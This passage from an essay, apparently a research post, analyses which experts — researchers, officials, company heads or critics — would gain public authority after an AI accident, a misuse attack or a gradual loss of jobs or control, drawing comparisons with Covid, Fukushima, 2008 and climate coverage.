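Several governments have set up institutes that could supply an AI equivalent of Anthony Fauci. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation the same year. The head of South Korea's institute said that such institutes around the world were moving from theoretical threats to security risks, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. If so, their staff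 will be better prepared to explain an attack than a gradual loss of control.

The American centre is in a weak position to become a public voice. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #172* that the government told it in June 2026 to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models. A draft bill from the same month, described in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, would give the centre a legal basis and $100 million a year, but the money would not help its director speak in an emergency if the White House wanted silence. Canada's climate scientists disappeared from the news under similar rules.

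Two international bodies have more scientific weight. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which summarises research for governments and first appeared in January 2025. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not recommend policies. Both work more like the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, than like a health agency. Their members have to agree on long reports, so they can speak for the body after publication but not a few hours after an accident. Climate scientists were more prominent in Canadian newspapers in the year of a major IPCC report, and a report on AI could have the same effect if it appeared while attention was already high.

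### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Early in an AI accident, the people with the most relevant knowledge are likely to work for the company that caused it, just as they worked for the nuclear plant's operator at Fukushima. Outside researchers can test AI products that are on sale, but they usually cannot examine a company's unreleased models or its records of an accident. During Covid, by contrast, any well-equipped laboratory could study the virus within weeks. Booth reports that the laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI did not have to disclose the July break-in.

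Leading AI companies have also warned about their own products, which banks before 2008 and the Japanese nuclear industry did not do. A meltdown contradicted what nuclear engineers had told the public. An AI disaster could seem to prove Altman, Amodei and Hassabis right, since all three signed the statement on extinction. It could also make them look worse, because they kept building something they had called dangerous. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes the related criticism that Amodei expects powerful AI within one or two years, yet wants to start with transparency laws and add stricter ones later, when there may be little time left. Which reaction prevails may depend on whether a company had promised that this particular accident could not happen.

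Scientific standing is also harder to measure. AI researchers often earn citations for making systems work better, which is a different skill from judging how they could fail. Suppose one researcher has 100,000 citations, 500 of them for work on AI's risks, while another has 5,000, all for work on risks. A reporter who looks up the totals will call the first, who has 20 times as many citations overall, even though the second has 10 times as many for work on risks.

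Even with a perfect measure of experts' standing, a reporter would not know whom to believe. Hinton and Bengio shared their Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years and has dismissed fears of extinction. Newspapers that gave both sides of the climate debate equal space after the mid-1990s misled their readers. But equal space might fairly reflect expert opinion on how dangerous AI is, and it makes little sense to call either side contrarian. Because eminent experts disagree, a party or company can also find one who sincerely supports its position.

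A very large number of people have given early warnings about AI, too. They have predicted so many different dangers that some of them will be able to claim they were right after almost any accident, so one correct warning is even weaker evidence than it was in 2008.

### What each explanation predicts

An accident at one company, an attack by people misusing AI, and a gradual loss of jobs or control would probably each bring different experts to public attention. The predictions below are informed guesses, because they are based on a few episodes that differ from AI and from each other.

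| Explanation | Accident at one company | Misuse attack | Gradual loss of jobs or control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific standing | Leading researchers on testing and controlling AI | Leading specialists in whatever the attackers targeted | Labour economists on jobs, AI safety researchers on control |
| Official position | The company's executives, then government officials | Heads of security, police or health agencies | Labour ministers and central bankers on jobs, nobody obvious on control |
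| Media skill and earlier fame | Hinton, Bengio and familiar company heads | Regular television commentators on security | Company heads, entertainers and columnists |
| Discrediting of insiders | Former employees and outside testers | Critics of the developer, or of agencies that missed warnings | Critics, but only slowly |
| Political conflict | Experts for and against new rules, after some weeks | Experts who blame different culprits | Experts whom unions, employers and parties promote |

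Several explanations sometimes predict that reporters will choose the same expert. Bengio has high scientific standing, chairs an international report and was well known before any accident, so if he appeared on every news programme after one, it would be hard to tell why reporters chose him. Experts with only one of these advantages, such as a little-known official or a leading researcher who has never been on television, would make better test cases.

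**Scientific standing** should matter most after a misuse attack. If attackers used AI to help spread a disease, reporters could call virologists, whose records they know how to check. A researcher could compare the experts in the news with a random sample of others in the field, as the German team did for Covid. If the experts in the news had no better records, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. After a company accident, the same result would be evidence against it, but the comparison should use only work on AI safety. In a debate about jobs, business leaders and celebrities seem quite likely to appear more often than leading labour economists, which would count against standing. Standing made no clear difference in the German debates that were mainly about policy. For a gradual loss of control, a long run of coverage without the leading safety researchers would count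 against standing.

**Official position** also makes its firmest prediction about an attack, because security agencies would hold most of the evidence and ministers would have to respond. If independent specialists appeared more often than officials and official advisers in the first two weeks, the explanation would have failed in the case where it should be strongest. After an accident, it predicts that company executives will be heard first, if a senior job in the industry counts as a position, as it had to for the explanation to fit the City in 2008. Booth's article does not fit this prediction, but one article is weak evidence. A count of the main news programmes showing that outside groups led from the first day would be much stronger evidence against it.

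The explanation would be wrong about jobs if company heads explained the job figures to the public more often than did the ministers and central bankers responsible for them. It barely applies to a gradual loss of control, because no official is clearly responsible for that problem. Evidence from that case could count against the explanation only if a government created a post with that responsibility and reporters ignored whoever held it.

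**Media skill and earlier fame** would probably matter most when the risk is to jobs, since almost anyone can claim to speak about work. *Dream machine* (2026), a study of AI and the creative industries, ranks public figures by the number of articles that mention them. Altman came first with 32. Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated actress, had 30 and Taylor Swift had 18, while Hassabis and the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li had four each. A celebrity can be the subject of an article without commenting on AI, so the ranking measures fame more than authority.

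If most of the 25 most quoted experts for any of the three shocks had hardly appeared in the news during the previous year, that would count against earlier fame as an explanation. The threshold has to be this high because 11 of the top 25 Covid scientists in Italian newspapers had been almost unknown. Earlier fame and media skill also need separate tests, because if newcomers rose by explaining the event unusually well, only the earlier-fame explanation would have failed.

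**The discrediting of insiders** depends on a broken promise. If a company says its safeguards will prevent a certain kind of accident and the accident happens anyway, former employees and outside testers should gain a larger share of the coverage over the next few months, while people with company ties lose some of theirs. The explanation would be doubtful if the insiders' share stayed the same for six months. The prediction is weaker after an attack, because people may blame the attackers more than the developer. But if the developer had promised that its model could not help attackers, and its staff were still the main people explaining the attack to the public, that would also count against the explanation.

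When change is gradual, no single event shows that a reassurance was wrong. If economists say new jobs will replace the old ones, it may take ten years to show they were mistaken. The explanation therefore predicts that they would lose authority slowly. A sudden switch to outside critics before any forecast had clearly failed would need another cause. Those critics may not be academics. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* drew attention to an essay in which Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, argued that AI job losses could cause failures throughout the economy.

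**Political conflict** should be strongest over jobs, because employers, unions and parties already have organisations that can promote experts who support their positions. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news outlets already emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks from AI, and that the mix of risks covered differs between countries. If unemployment rose sharply and left- and right-wing newspapers still relied on the same economists a year later, that would be evidence against political conflict as an explanation. Comparing which experts these newspapers rely on would also test the explanation for loss of control of AI, where companies would have most to lose from new limits.

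After an accident, the two sides should start citing different experts once politicians propose rules that would cost companies money. If they kept citing the same experts, that would count against the explanation. After an attack, the division could come sooner if one party blamed the government and another blamed a foreign state or the company whose model the attackers used. But a frightened opposition might also support the government, as the main British opposition did during the bank rescue. Such broad agreement would not refute the explanation, but a bitter party dispute in which both sides promoted the same experts would.

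Trust in AI experts already shows signs of splitting along party lines. In late 2025 the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, cited this as further evidence that the company was left-wing and opposed to Donald Trump, according to Transformer. One organisation called it "the wokest AI company". If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, became the best-known expert on AI risk after an accident, he could lose the trust of half the public, as Fauci did, and he would start with a disadvantage that Fauci did not have in April 2020.

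A gradual loss of jobs or control might not cause an attention shock. Scientists' warnings about the climate got little notice until a drought gave reporters something to film. A wave of layoffs at one famous employer could draw similar attention to job losses. Loss of control is harder to film, and most people might first hear of it through an accident. The experts who gained public authority would then be those who could explain the accident.
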